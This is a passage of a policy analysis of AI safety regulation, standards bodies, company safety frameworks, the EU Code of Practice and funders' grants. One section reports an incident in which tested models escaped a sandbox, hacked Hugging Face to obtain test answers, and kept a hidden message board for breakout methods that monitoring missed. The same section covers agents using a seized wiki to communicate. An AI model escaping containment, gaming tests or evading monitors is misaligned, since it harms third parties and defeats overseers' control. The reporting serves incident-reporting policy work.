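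ARI and its allies can't claim all the credit for that. Trahan made the announcement 16 days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, a victory that gave the party less reason to accept the industry's terms.

Companies write bills too. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic circulated a draft that would have preempted SB 53. Under the draft, the government could have asked a court to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and "imminent" and the model might kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the bill could make it harder to block dangerous models than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would change the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds. Advocates have to read closely to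 notice how much "imminent" excludes, and standards drafters need the same skill.

None of these proposals has become law. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

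The new Congress may be more willing to legislate on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and they are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

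### What $19 million bought in New York

In 2026 Alex Bores, who had carried the RAISE Act through the New York Assembly, ran for Congress in the state's 12th district. Public First, a network of political committees connected to ARI, spent heavily to elect him, while Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation, spent heavily to defeat him. Leicht puts the spending at $19 million. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won the Democratic primary.

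A former CAIP employee estimated in 2025 that all direct advocacy on AI safety cost about $20 million a year, out of roughly $800 million spent on AI safety. The estimate is very rough, and advocacy's share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent. Still, the primary in one district seems to have cost about as much as a year of that advocacy.

Leicht argues that heavy spending through a few well-known organisations is self-defeating. Opponents can easily identify the source, raise money against it, and often cancel the effect for a fraction of the cost. Each side then has a reason to enter any race the other enters, because a win would help the other side's reputation as well as its candidate. Other politicians see how expensive the subject has become and avoid it. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members to take no position on AI.

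Leicht proposes instead to fund many organisations with different political allies. A Republican who worries about national security and a Democrat who distrusts technology companies could then each hear a case for frontier safety from someone they trust. Once a politician cares about the subject and has the support to hold that position, more money achieves little unless there is enough to decide an election, which is much harder to do. Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become large donors as those companies go public, so new groups would have to build their reputations before that money arrives.

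Supporters of a single large effort reply that Democrats will lead on technology regulation, and that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. They conclude that a donor should back the one coalition that could win. This is a serious argument, and the November results strengthen it. One primary can't settle it, especially one in which the winner had been ahead all along. The New York race does show that $19 million is not enough to guarantee a seat for a well-regarded candidate. The same money could pay for almost 40 full-time committee posts for three years, at the earlier example's $480,000 each, though a funder would struggle to find 40 people able to do the work.

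### A required framework with no required level

SB 53 requires companies to keep the promises in their safety frameworks but sets no minimum standard for those promises. In November 2025 ARI pointed out that a company could publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant, and still comply with the law. A more careful company could promise to delay a release whenever outside testers found a serious danger, and later drop the promise by publishing a new version of its framework. ARI also noted that SB 53 has no regular system for checking whether companies follow their frameworks.

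A formal standard could supply the missing level. ARI wanted any federal law to let government agencies start formal standard-setting processes and require companies to meet the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. This would give developers a reason to adopt strict standards, which they now lack. It would also help keep the law current. Congress can take years to amend a statute even when its members agree on the need, while an agency with the right powers could adopt a revised standard on its own. ARI still thought standards were too slow for emergencies and asked for separate powers to handle them.

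SB 53 already gives standards a small role by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer could describe this vaguely, but a clear standard on a topic such as testing for dangerous abilities would make a vague description look worse.

From 2028, Illinois will require an auditor to examine each large frontier developer every year. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, companies with weak frameworks will pass most easily, so the audits will need more definite criteria. An ISO standard begun in January 2027 would appear between July 2028 and January 2030, probably too late for the first audits. The auditors will have to borrow criteria from evaluators or write their own, and whatever they use is likely to become the starting point for a later standard. A researcher who wants to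 influence that standard might do more by helping the first auditors than by waiting for a committee to form.

Relying on the committee is risky, however. If a legislature asks a standards body how much risk is acceptable, and the body leaves that to the company, as the European risk management draft does, neither has set a level. An advocate who understands how committees drop disputed clauses could ask for a law that requires an agency to set the minimum if the standard doesn't. Few lobbyists would think of this provision, and most committee members aren't in a position to request it.

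A committee seat is therefore worth more if advocates succeed. Someone who expects Congress to pass a law in 2027 with a standards clause like ARI's has more reason to start learning committee procedure now than someone who expects another stalemate.

### What a researcher would bring to it

CAIP's lack of technical expertise suggests that researchers could help by supplying it. A researcher can tell an advocate whether a proposed test measures what the bill's drafters think it measures, or whether a threshold based on computing power will still catch the dangerous models in three years. She can also demonstrate risks directly, as research teams from around the country did for congressional staff at CAIP's demonstration day. A demonstration suits people who have 20 minutes a year for the subject better than a report does.

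Writing papers prepares a researcher less well for the rest of an advocate's job. A good paper sets out its uncertainties, but a staffer needs one request and a short reason for it, in words the staffer's boss could repeat to voters. Advocates also have to know which members owe favours to whom, when a committee chair will accept an amendment, and which parts of a proposal to give up. They work with allies who disagree with them about nearly everything else. People learn these things mostly by working in politics, and most AI safety advocates have more than ten years' experience. In 2025 there were more than ten fellowships to train AI safety researchers and none that led directly into advocacy.

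A researcher who changed careers would therefore probably start near the bottom, and the field would lose an experienced researcher and gain a junior lobbyist. One of the online critics similarly argued that few people are good at both jobs. But a governance researcher who has already worked in a legislature, or who finds that nobody reads her policy papers, would give up less by switching, and her contacts may be worth more than her next report.

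A researcher who becomes known for attacking one party's bill can also lose some credibility. Members of that party may stop treating her as a neutral expert, and so may delegates on a standards committee, where companies on both sides of a dispute have to trust her technical judgement. Giving the same briefing to offices of both parties, as CAIP tried to do, reduces that risk.

Most technical researchers would do better to stay in research and help advocates from there. They could spend two days on a draft bill, marking the definitions that would fail in practice and writing replacements, much as they might during a standard's public enquiry. They could also testify at a hearing or answer an advocate's questions the night before a meeting. Those who work for American charities should first ask what their employer allows, because tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do.

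## Work on developers' safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

The safety frameworks that several American states now regulate began as a voluntary scheme that a small non-profit did much to design. In September 2023 ARC Evals, the group that became METR, proposed that every frontier developer publish a "responsible scaling policy". In it, the developer would state which dangerous abilities it could manage with its existing safeguards, and when it would stop deploying models, or stop training more capable ones, until those safeguards improved. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier and credited ARC Evals with ideas behind it. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

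Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. By the spring of 2025, 12 companies had frameworks.

The Paris summit took place seventeen months after ARC Evals' proposal. The European Commission had requested the standard that became EN 18286 four months before the proposal, but the standard's public enquiry didn't begin until eight months after the summit. ARC Evals' idea spread quickly through company policies partly because nobody had to vote on it and each company could write the difficult parts itself.

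That freedom also limits how much credit outsiders can take. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks increasingly share a structure but differ in their terms and in how companies apply them. This fits how they were written, with ARC Evals supplying an outline and the companies choosing the thresholds. Developers were already testing for dangerous abilities and might have written policies of some kind anyway. Companies can also ignore a researcher who proposes an improvement today, whereas a standards working group has to deal with the comments it receives during an enquiry.

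### How companies have changed their frameworks

Companies can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities its framework tracked as possible sources of severe harm, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the new version also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, and that OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this.

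FAR.AI published its first persuasion tests two months later. OpenAI's newer model did well on them by February 2026, so removing persuasion from the framework may have done little harm in that case. Adler's complaint is more worrying, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they don't notice it was removed.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its original policy's unilateral commitment to pause if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. The new policy recast the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on and set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the new policy's emphasis on openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

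Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, since a company is unlikely to keep a burdensome promise that its competitors have not made. It is also a good argument for rules that bind those competitors, which no company can write on its own. The revision did introduce regular risk reports, and METR's reviews in 2026 show that outsiders can use them to find weak reasoning. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons for a material change to its framework, but the developer does not need anyone's permission to make the change. The same company would have to persuade a working group and then the national bodies to weaken a published standard.

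### Ratings from outside

SaferAI has tried to embarrass companies with weak safety frameworks by publishing ratings. In its first ratings, in October 2024, Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2 out of 5, and xAI scored 0. After Anthropic replaced some precisely defined thresholds with more general descriptions in a new version of its policy, SaferAI cut its score to 1.9. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and considered all five weak.

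It is hard to find a company that changed anything because of these scores. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, but the deadline agreed in Seoul, which fell that month, explains the timing at least as well. Anthropic's lower score also did not lead the industry to use more precise thresholds; a year later, Ziosi and colleagues found that thresholds in the frameworks still tended to be qualitative.

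Ratings may still help journalists, investors and legislators who would never read twelve frameworks. They also take little work, because raters need only public documents, not access to the models. But a company can raise its score by writing a better document, and a rater who sees only documents cannot tell whether the company's conduct has improved.

### Nine months to write the Code

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names nine of them as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, who led the Oxford comparison of frameworks and standards. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose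 models, selected the drafters for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Hundreds of people from industry, academia and civil society took part, with three rounds of feedback by the third draft.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for general-purpose models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The drafters cut the number of safety and security commitments from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final text. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the AI Act. The chairs wrote in the chapter that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier.

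| | Code of Practice, safety chapter | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Nine independent experts chosen by the AI Office | A working group under national delegations |
| Time to a published text | 9 months | 38 months |
| Time until the authorities can enforce the duties it supports | 22 months | More than 54 months |
| Companies covered | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
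| Legal effect | A recognised way to show compliance | Presumption of conformity |

The Code was drafted faster than a standard, but it may have taken each drafter as much time. A vice-chair who spent half of a 40-hour week on the Code for nine months would have worked 780 hours, the same as five hours a week on a standards committee for three years. The drafters could, however, decide the wording without waiting for national votes. Few researchers could take such a role, because the AI Office appointed only nine people to lead the safety chapter. Most participants could only comment, which probably took much less time and gave them much less influence.

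Companies may decline to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate methods. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still meet the Act's requirements.

The AI Office has been able to enforce those requirements since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding documents, getting access to models for evaluation and requiring a company to reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties did not change these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose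 models on 24 August.

### From company policy to legal commitment

The Code's first commitment turns the voluntary safety framework into a way of complying with the law. Signatories agree to create, implement and update a state-of-the-art framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable. The third draft cites industry best practice as one of its influences. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares that draft's safety measures with relevant passages from companies' public documents. When a company calls a measure impractical, a drafter can use such a comparison to point to a competitor that has already promised to adopt it.

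Outside researchers kept contributing after publication. In November, METR, which had proposed the original policies two years earlier, produced an outline of a safety framework that a regulator would read (METR, 2025). Many of the outline's headings correspond to the Code's measures. It covers reproducible tests, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, safety margins, and what should trigger a reassessment of the framework, and it includes a changelog.

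A changelog would have dealt with Adler's complaint about OpenAI if the company had filled it in honestly. It would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. But the AI Office could ask a signatory why it had weakened a safeguard and whether the remaining risk was still acceptable, and a company that gives incomplete information can be fined. The Code leaves each company to justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as the draft European risk management standard does.

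The AI Office also needs people who can judge the answers. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A researcher who likes the Code but is too late to help draft it might consider joining the unit, which checks compliance and is small enough that another experienced evaluator could make a real difference.

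### What OpenAI had to report about Hugging Face

The EU rules faced an early test in July 2026, when the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the incident. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could attack computer systems. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

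OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference in August. Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that copies of the models had used an internal software tool as a message board to share ways of breaking out. OpenAI found the board, reset it and closed the flaws behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The monitoring system meant to catch such behaviour missed it. Staff discovered the problem about two months later, while dealing with an unrelated outage.

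Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company whose model has systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Code sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The report must include a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them, corrective actions and a root cause analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The company then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. American state laws require much less. Arnold and Llerena argue that these laws may not cover the wiki incident, and that a report under them would need little more than the date and a brief summary.

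OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and Küsters thinks the incident probably falls within that exemption. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even models a company never releases may come under the Act.

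The exemption explicitly excludes real-world testing. MLex (2026) observed that this makes it unclear what happens when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The involvement of Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, seems to strengthen the case for a duty to report. OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting if the unreleased model had acted alone.

OpenAI's reporting of other incidents was less complete. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. They had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Outside researchers uncovered both incidents. Euractiv reported in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on either, but The Next Web, citing Reuters, said OpenAI had filed one about the wiki. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless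 tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had looked for security flaws to exploit.

The wiki shows why the wording of the duty matters. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm there, so neither of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Yet a safety researcher would want a regulator to hear about a group of agents that sets up its own communication channel. She could help by writing a definition that covers loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, without requiring a company to report every agent that opens the wrong website. Küsters suggests that the Commission use the Code or guidance to clarify how companies should report incidents during testing, which would be much quicker than waiting for a standard.

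The AI Office has since pressed for more information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed as a result.

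The rules let the AI Office demand answers, but they left room for dispute about what OpenAI had to report. Signatories of an open letter quoted by Uuk point to another weakness, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including figures on computing power and test results. The EU would still need that ability even with better frameworks or a formal standard.

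### Frameworks beside risk management standards

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues published the Oxford comparison of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with general guidance such as ISO 31000 and more specialised standards such as ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. The frameworks and the standards have different weaknesses, which is the main reason to combine them.

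Standards are stronger than AI frameworks on how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours. AI frameworks more often describe a catastrophe to avoid and an ability that might lead to it, but they rarely include an estimate of how likely the catastrophe would be if a model had that ability. Readers also can't tell whether the fourth level on a company's scale for weapons risks is as dangerous as the fourth level on its scale for automated AI research.

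Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model crosses a company's threshold for helping people make a biological weapon, so the company adds safeguards. The company expects 2,000 serious attempts at misuse a year, and the safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, which leaves 20. If one in a thousand of those would lead to an attack, the annual chance of an attack is about 2 per cent. A framework might record only that the model crossed the threshold and that the safeguards are in place. Someone using a risk management standard would also want the 2 per cent estimate, to compare with a limit.

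Nobody knows the one-in-a-thousand figure with any confidence. Under ISO 31000, companies should consider the limits of their knowledge and the reliability of their information, but the frameworks tended not to mention either. If companies had to write down their guesses, outsiders could at least dispute them.

Standards also separate two decisions that frameworks often merge. Under an ISO and IEC guide on safety, a company evaluates the risk before it applies safeguards, to help choose them, and again afterwards, to help decide whether to release the product. Microsoft's framework made this distinction, but most others did not. The medical device standard also requires companies that reuse an earlier risk analysis to examine systematically how differences between the old and new products could create a hazard. An AI developer that relies on tests of an earlier model could do the same.

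The frameworks have practical ideas that a standards committee could borrow. Microsoft and Anthropic start with a quick check for signs of a dangerous ability and do a deeper evaluation only if they find some, which saves effort when there are many risks to cover. Google tests models with extra tools attached, because users will attach them too. Meta ties its risk levels to specific decisions, such as stopping development or withholding a release. Some frameworks also provide for incident reports, which the general risk standards that Ziosi and colleagues examined do not explicitly address.

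Some problems will need new work from both sides. A risk assessment under a standard usually starts from a product's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that a company could define the context for its own internal uses, where it knows what it is doing with the model. This seems more urgent after the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that did the damage.

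Ziosi and colleagues conclude that joining the two would make risk management more coherent and easier to harmonise between countries. Their proposed standard would have a company set out its options before testing and say which results lead to which decision, who takes part and how it handles missing evidence. However, they compared only documents, and acknowledge that companies may do some of the missing work without publishing it. A standard would add most at companies that aren't doing that work at all.

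### Text for a later standard, and when to join

Under Article 55, developers may rely on the Code to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A standard for general-purpose models would therefore take over the Code's role. Its drafters would have good reasons to start from the Code, because signatories will already have built their procedures around it and the AI Office will know which measures it could check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that the Code's safety chapter may also indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

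A researcher can therefore influence a future standard before its committee meets. If she writes a better definition of a serious incident, or a sound method for turning test results into an estimate of risk, companies might put it in their frameworks and the AI Office might recommend it in guidance. A few years of use would show which parts work, and a committee could then adopt them without her having spent those years in its meetings. Some people already carry ideas between these stages. Ziosi helped lead the drafting of the Code, and Siméon Campos of SaferAI worked on both the Oxford comparison and the study that matched the Code's third draft to companies' practices.

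The committee could also make the text worse. Standards bodies drop clauses their members cannot agree on, and a company that accepted a measure in a voluntary code may resist it in a document that competitors and courts will use for years. A weak standard would matter more than a weak framework, because companies that followed it would gain the presumption of conformity. Someone who knows why the Code's drafters chose a particular phrase would be most useful on the committee when members are deciding whether to drop or weaken it.

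That is a reason to wait, since the Commission wants to see how the Code works before it requests a standard. If the request came in January 2027 and drafting took as long as it did for EN 18286, the public enquiry would open 29 months later, in June 2029. A newcomer who joined at the start and needed 18 months to learn the procedures would know them by July 2028, with almost a year of drafting left. She would still miss some early choices about structure, so it would help if a few people like Gealy were already experienced committee members. Most other researchers who care about frontier models could work on frameworks and the Code for now, and join when the request arrives.

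## How funders have decided whether to pay for standards work

For a few people to be experienced committee members by the time the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models, somebody has to pay them in the meantime. Private funders have rarely paid for standards work of any kind. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has the longest record among them. It has given more than $4 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

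Most of Open Philanthropy's standards money went to two recipients in Berkeley, California. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) is the university centre whose risk profile the AI Standards Lab planned to turn into standards text. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that supports university research groups, including CLTC. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, lists the first two grants in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards* and *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity — AI Standards*.

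Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 the fund supported three groups that work on standards (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The Ford Foundation made a smaller grant to the Partnership on AI that year. The table also includes one evaluation grant, to Stanford University, for comparison.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount |
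|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Good Ventures | BERI | Develop and implement AI safety standards | $300,000 |
| July 2021 | Good Ventures | CLTC | Develop and implement AI standards | $25,000 |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | Develop and implement AI safety standards | $210,000 |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | CLTC | Develop and implement AI standards | $20,000 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | Risk management frameworks, analysis of AI standards | $713,000 |
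| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | CLTC | Risk management frameworks, analysis of AI standards | $200,000 |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy | AI Standards Lab | AI standards and risk management frameworks | $200,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | General support | $328,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | SaferAI | General support | $311,000 |
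| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | BERI and CLTC's joint work | General support | $141,000 |
| May 2025 | Ford Foundation | Partnership on AI | Auditing, disclosure and standards for open models | $100,000 |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy | Stanford University | Benchmark of AI agents' cybersecurity abilities | $2,937,000 |

The eleven standards grants total $2,548,000, which is less than Open Philanthropy gave Stanford for a single benchmark. That total overstates the spending on standards, because SaferAI and CLTC can spend their general support on other work. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford another $880,000 to test how well AI agents generate research ideas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*. In December 2025 it gave a team led from Waterloo $412,500 for technical work on safer AI systems. The Center for AI Policy's executive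 director put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance alone at more than $100 million a year. At that rate, the $913,000 Open Philanthropy gave the two Berkeley recipients in 2024 was less than 1 per cent of its annual governance spending.

These totals are weak evidence of what the funders thought of standards. A benchmark needs a laboratory and a lot of computing power, while a committee seat needs one person's salary. Few groups may have applied for standards funding. Open Philanthropy's most recent call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, listed standards development among the eligible subjects, according to the grants directory Granted AI.

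The stated purpose of the funding changed from developing and implementing standards in 2021 and 2022 to risk management frameworks and the analysis of standards in 2024. Open Philanthropy may have come to prefer study to participation, or the Berkeley researchers may only have described their plans differently. Open Philanthropy did not explain in its public notes, which are one or two sentences long, why the amount quadrupled.

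### How twelve people divided $34 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says more about how it decides. For its 2025 round, it recruited twelve evaluators, called Recommenders. For each application, a Recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. Jaan Tallinn makes similar estimates for the money entrusted to each Recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the budget, the Recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates, and Tallinn makes final adjustments.

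A simplified example shows why this suits a question about marginal value. Suppose a Recommender has $200,000 to assign. She thinks the first $100,000 for a standards group would do 8 units of good, but the second only 3, because the group knows of just one good person to hire. She thinks an evaluation group would do 6 units with each $100,000. She should give $100,000 to each group. If she thought the evaluation group would do 9 units with each $100,000, the standards group would get nothing, although her opinion of it would be the same.

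The fund divided the twelve Recommenders into a Main Track of six and two specialised tracks of three, one on freedom and one on fairness. The Main Track gave nothing to the three standards groups. A simulated Recommender that averaged all twelve people's estimates also gave them nothing. Almost two thirds of the $780,000 came from the Freedom Track, including all but $4,000 of SaferAI's grant.

Standards work therefore had a few strong supporters but no general backing. The Main Track's decision to give the standards groups nothing isn't strong evidence against them, because it also gave nothing to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a well-known research institute that received $756,000 from the rest of the process. The Freedom Track recommended almost $14 million, though it had expected to recommend between $2 million and $4 million. If it had kept to its estimate, the standards groups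 might have received much less.

Three applicants that test models or study their dangerous behaviour, METR, FAR.AI and Palisade Research, received $2.6 million between them, more than three times as much as the standards groups. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the sponsors of California's SB 53, received $899,000. Tallinn has also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million for safety research and evaluations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

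The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also reports what the fund would have done with more money, which is closer to what a new donor needs to know. With an extra $5 million, the fund would have given SaferAI $70,000 and METR $220,000. With an extra $15 million, it would have given them $240,000 and $1.21 million. The AI Standards Lab is not on the list, which omits any organization that would have received both less than $100,000 and less than a tenth of its original request.

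Based on those figures, the Recommenders thought an evaluation group could use a large sum much better than a standards group could. But METR has since raised about $71 million in commitments, so an extra dollar probably does less good there now than it did in 2025. Judging by public grants, nobody has given SaferAI or the AI Standards Lab anything comparable. A donor who copied the 2025 ranking today could easily misjudge where additional money would do the most good.

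### Adam Gleave's note on SaferAI

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has given the fullest public explanation of a grant to a standards group. He had a personal budget to give away on Manifund, a website where donors publish their grants and reasons. He put most of his remaining $125,000, about a quarter of his whole budget, into SaferAI.

SaferAI's leaders said they would use the next $300,000 to hire machine learning researchers to help build risk models, give part-time senior advisers more hours, and recruit a pool of research assistants. They would also start paying their executive director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants. They thought they could use more than €2 million in all. James Gealy already led the standards work, and the new researchers might have given him better material to take into meetings. But the plan included no committee seats, so a donor who wanted more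 hours in JTC 21's working groups would have had to ask for them.

Gleave thought SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on risk management and had good connections with policymakers. His main doubt was about its management. The leaders were inexperienced, the organisation was growing fast, and it was writing standards, rating companies and advising governments at the same time. These projects were complementary but needed coordinating. The more senior staff mostly had experience in neighbouring fields, such as aviation standards or risk management outside AI, so SaferAI had all the right skills, but they were spread across different people. It planned to narrow its focus over the following six months.

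Manifund's page on the grant also warns that AI companies lobby hard against safety standards that civil society groups propose, so many of SaferAI's efforts could fail even if done well. Every project in the area faced this risk, so it was a reason to expect a low success rate across the field, but it didn't favor funding a different standards group.

Gleave judged that SaferAI cleared the bar for technical work on AI governance, but he had not searched widely for alternatives and did not claim it was "the highest impact project at the margin". That was a reasonable basis for a grant of this size, since a thorough search might have cost a good part of the money. The best-documented decision to support a standards group therefore shows that one informed donor thought it was good, but not whether something else was better, which is what matters for opportunity cost.

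### Case studies from other industries

Open Philanthropy also paid people to find out how standards succeed. In 2023 one of its founders ran a project that offered at least $75 an hour, usually for up to 50 hours, for case studies of standards in other industries. A 50-hour study cost at least $3,750, and at that minimum BERI's first grant would have covered 80 of them.

The project counted voluntary rules from non-profits and industry groups as "standards", along with formal ones. People who wanted AI companies to adopt such rules disagreed about practical questions, which the studies were meant to settle with evidence. Who should write the first draft, and whom should they consult? How expensive can a standard be before companies refuse to adopt it? Can outside auditors stay independent and still know enough about a company to notice when it breaks the rules? Do voluntary standards often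 become law?

The organiser wanted cases that resembled advanced AI, which ruled out most of ISO's catalogue. Nuclear and biological safety appealed because the stakes are high, and finance because its risks are hard to see, so an inspector needs more than a checklist. The organiser also wanted examples of failure. Credit rating agencies, for example, became central to the economy and then misjudged the risks of the bonds they rated, which led supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much risk.

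An early study, on farm animal welfare, drew on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, a specialist in the subject. It suggested that the first version of a standard matters a lot, because the people who revise it usually try to keep about as many companies signed up as before. Protests by activists outside the standard-setting process had helped persuade companies to adopt stricter rules. Companies that signed up had some reason to comply even without audits, because a whistleblower could expose violations and a false claim of compliance could amount to fraud.

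If first versions matter as much as these findings suggest, a funder gets more from paying someone to join at the start than from paying for comments on the second edition. If outside pressure drives adoption, a grant to an advocacy group might do as much for a standard as a grant to one of its drafters. One conversation about hens and pigs is weak evidence for either, though, and compliance may be easier to check in animal welfare than in AI, because an inspector can usually see whether a cage is too small. Several of the studies are now public. They could show how standards had worked in other fields, but not what an AI safety researcher would give up to write one.

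### The grants Founders Pledge made instead

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge made five grants worth $1,164,600 to reduce the risks of frontier AI. None paid for a seat on a formal standards committee. Three of them, with about two thirds of the money, supported evaluation:

- FAR.AI received $500,000 to develop the tests of manipulation that a consortium was preparing for the EU AI Office.
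- Apart Research received $200,000 for a team that would spend six months testing models for manipulation and designing measures the AI Office could use.
- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard where officials and researchers could compare test results.

Founders Pledge reasoned that regulators had, or would soon have, the power to examine frontier models but lacked the means to test them for the right risks. The AI Office needed usable tests before its powers took effect that August, and a working group could not have met that deadline. EvalEval's format for recording results is the closest of the five to a standard.

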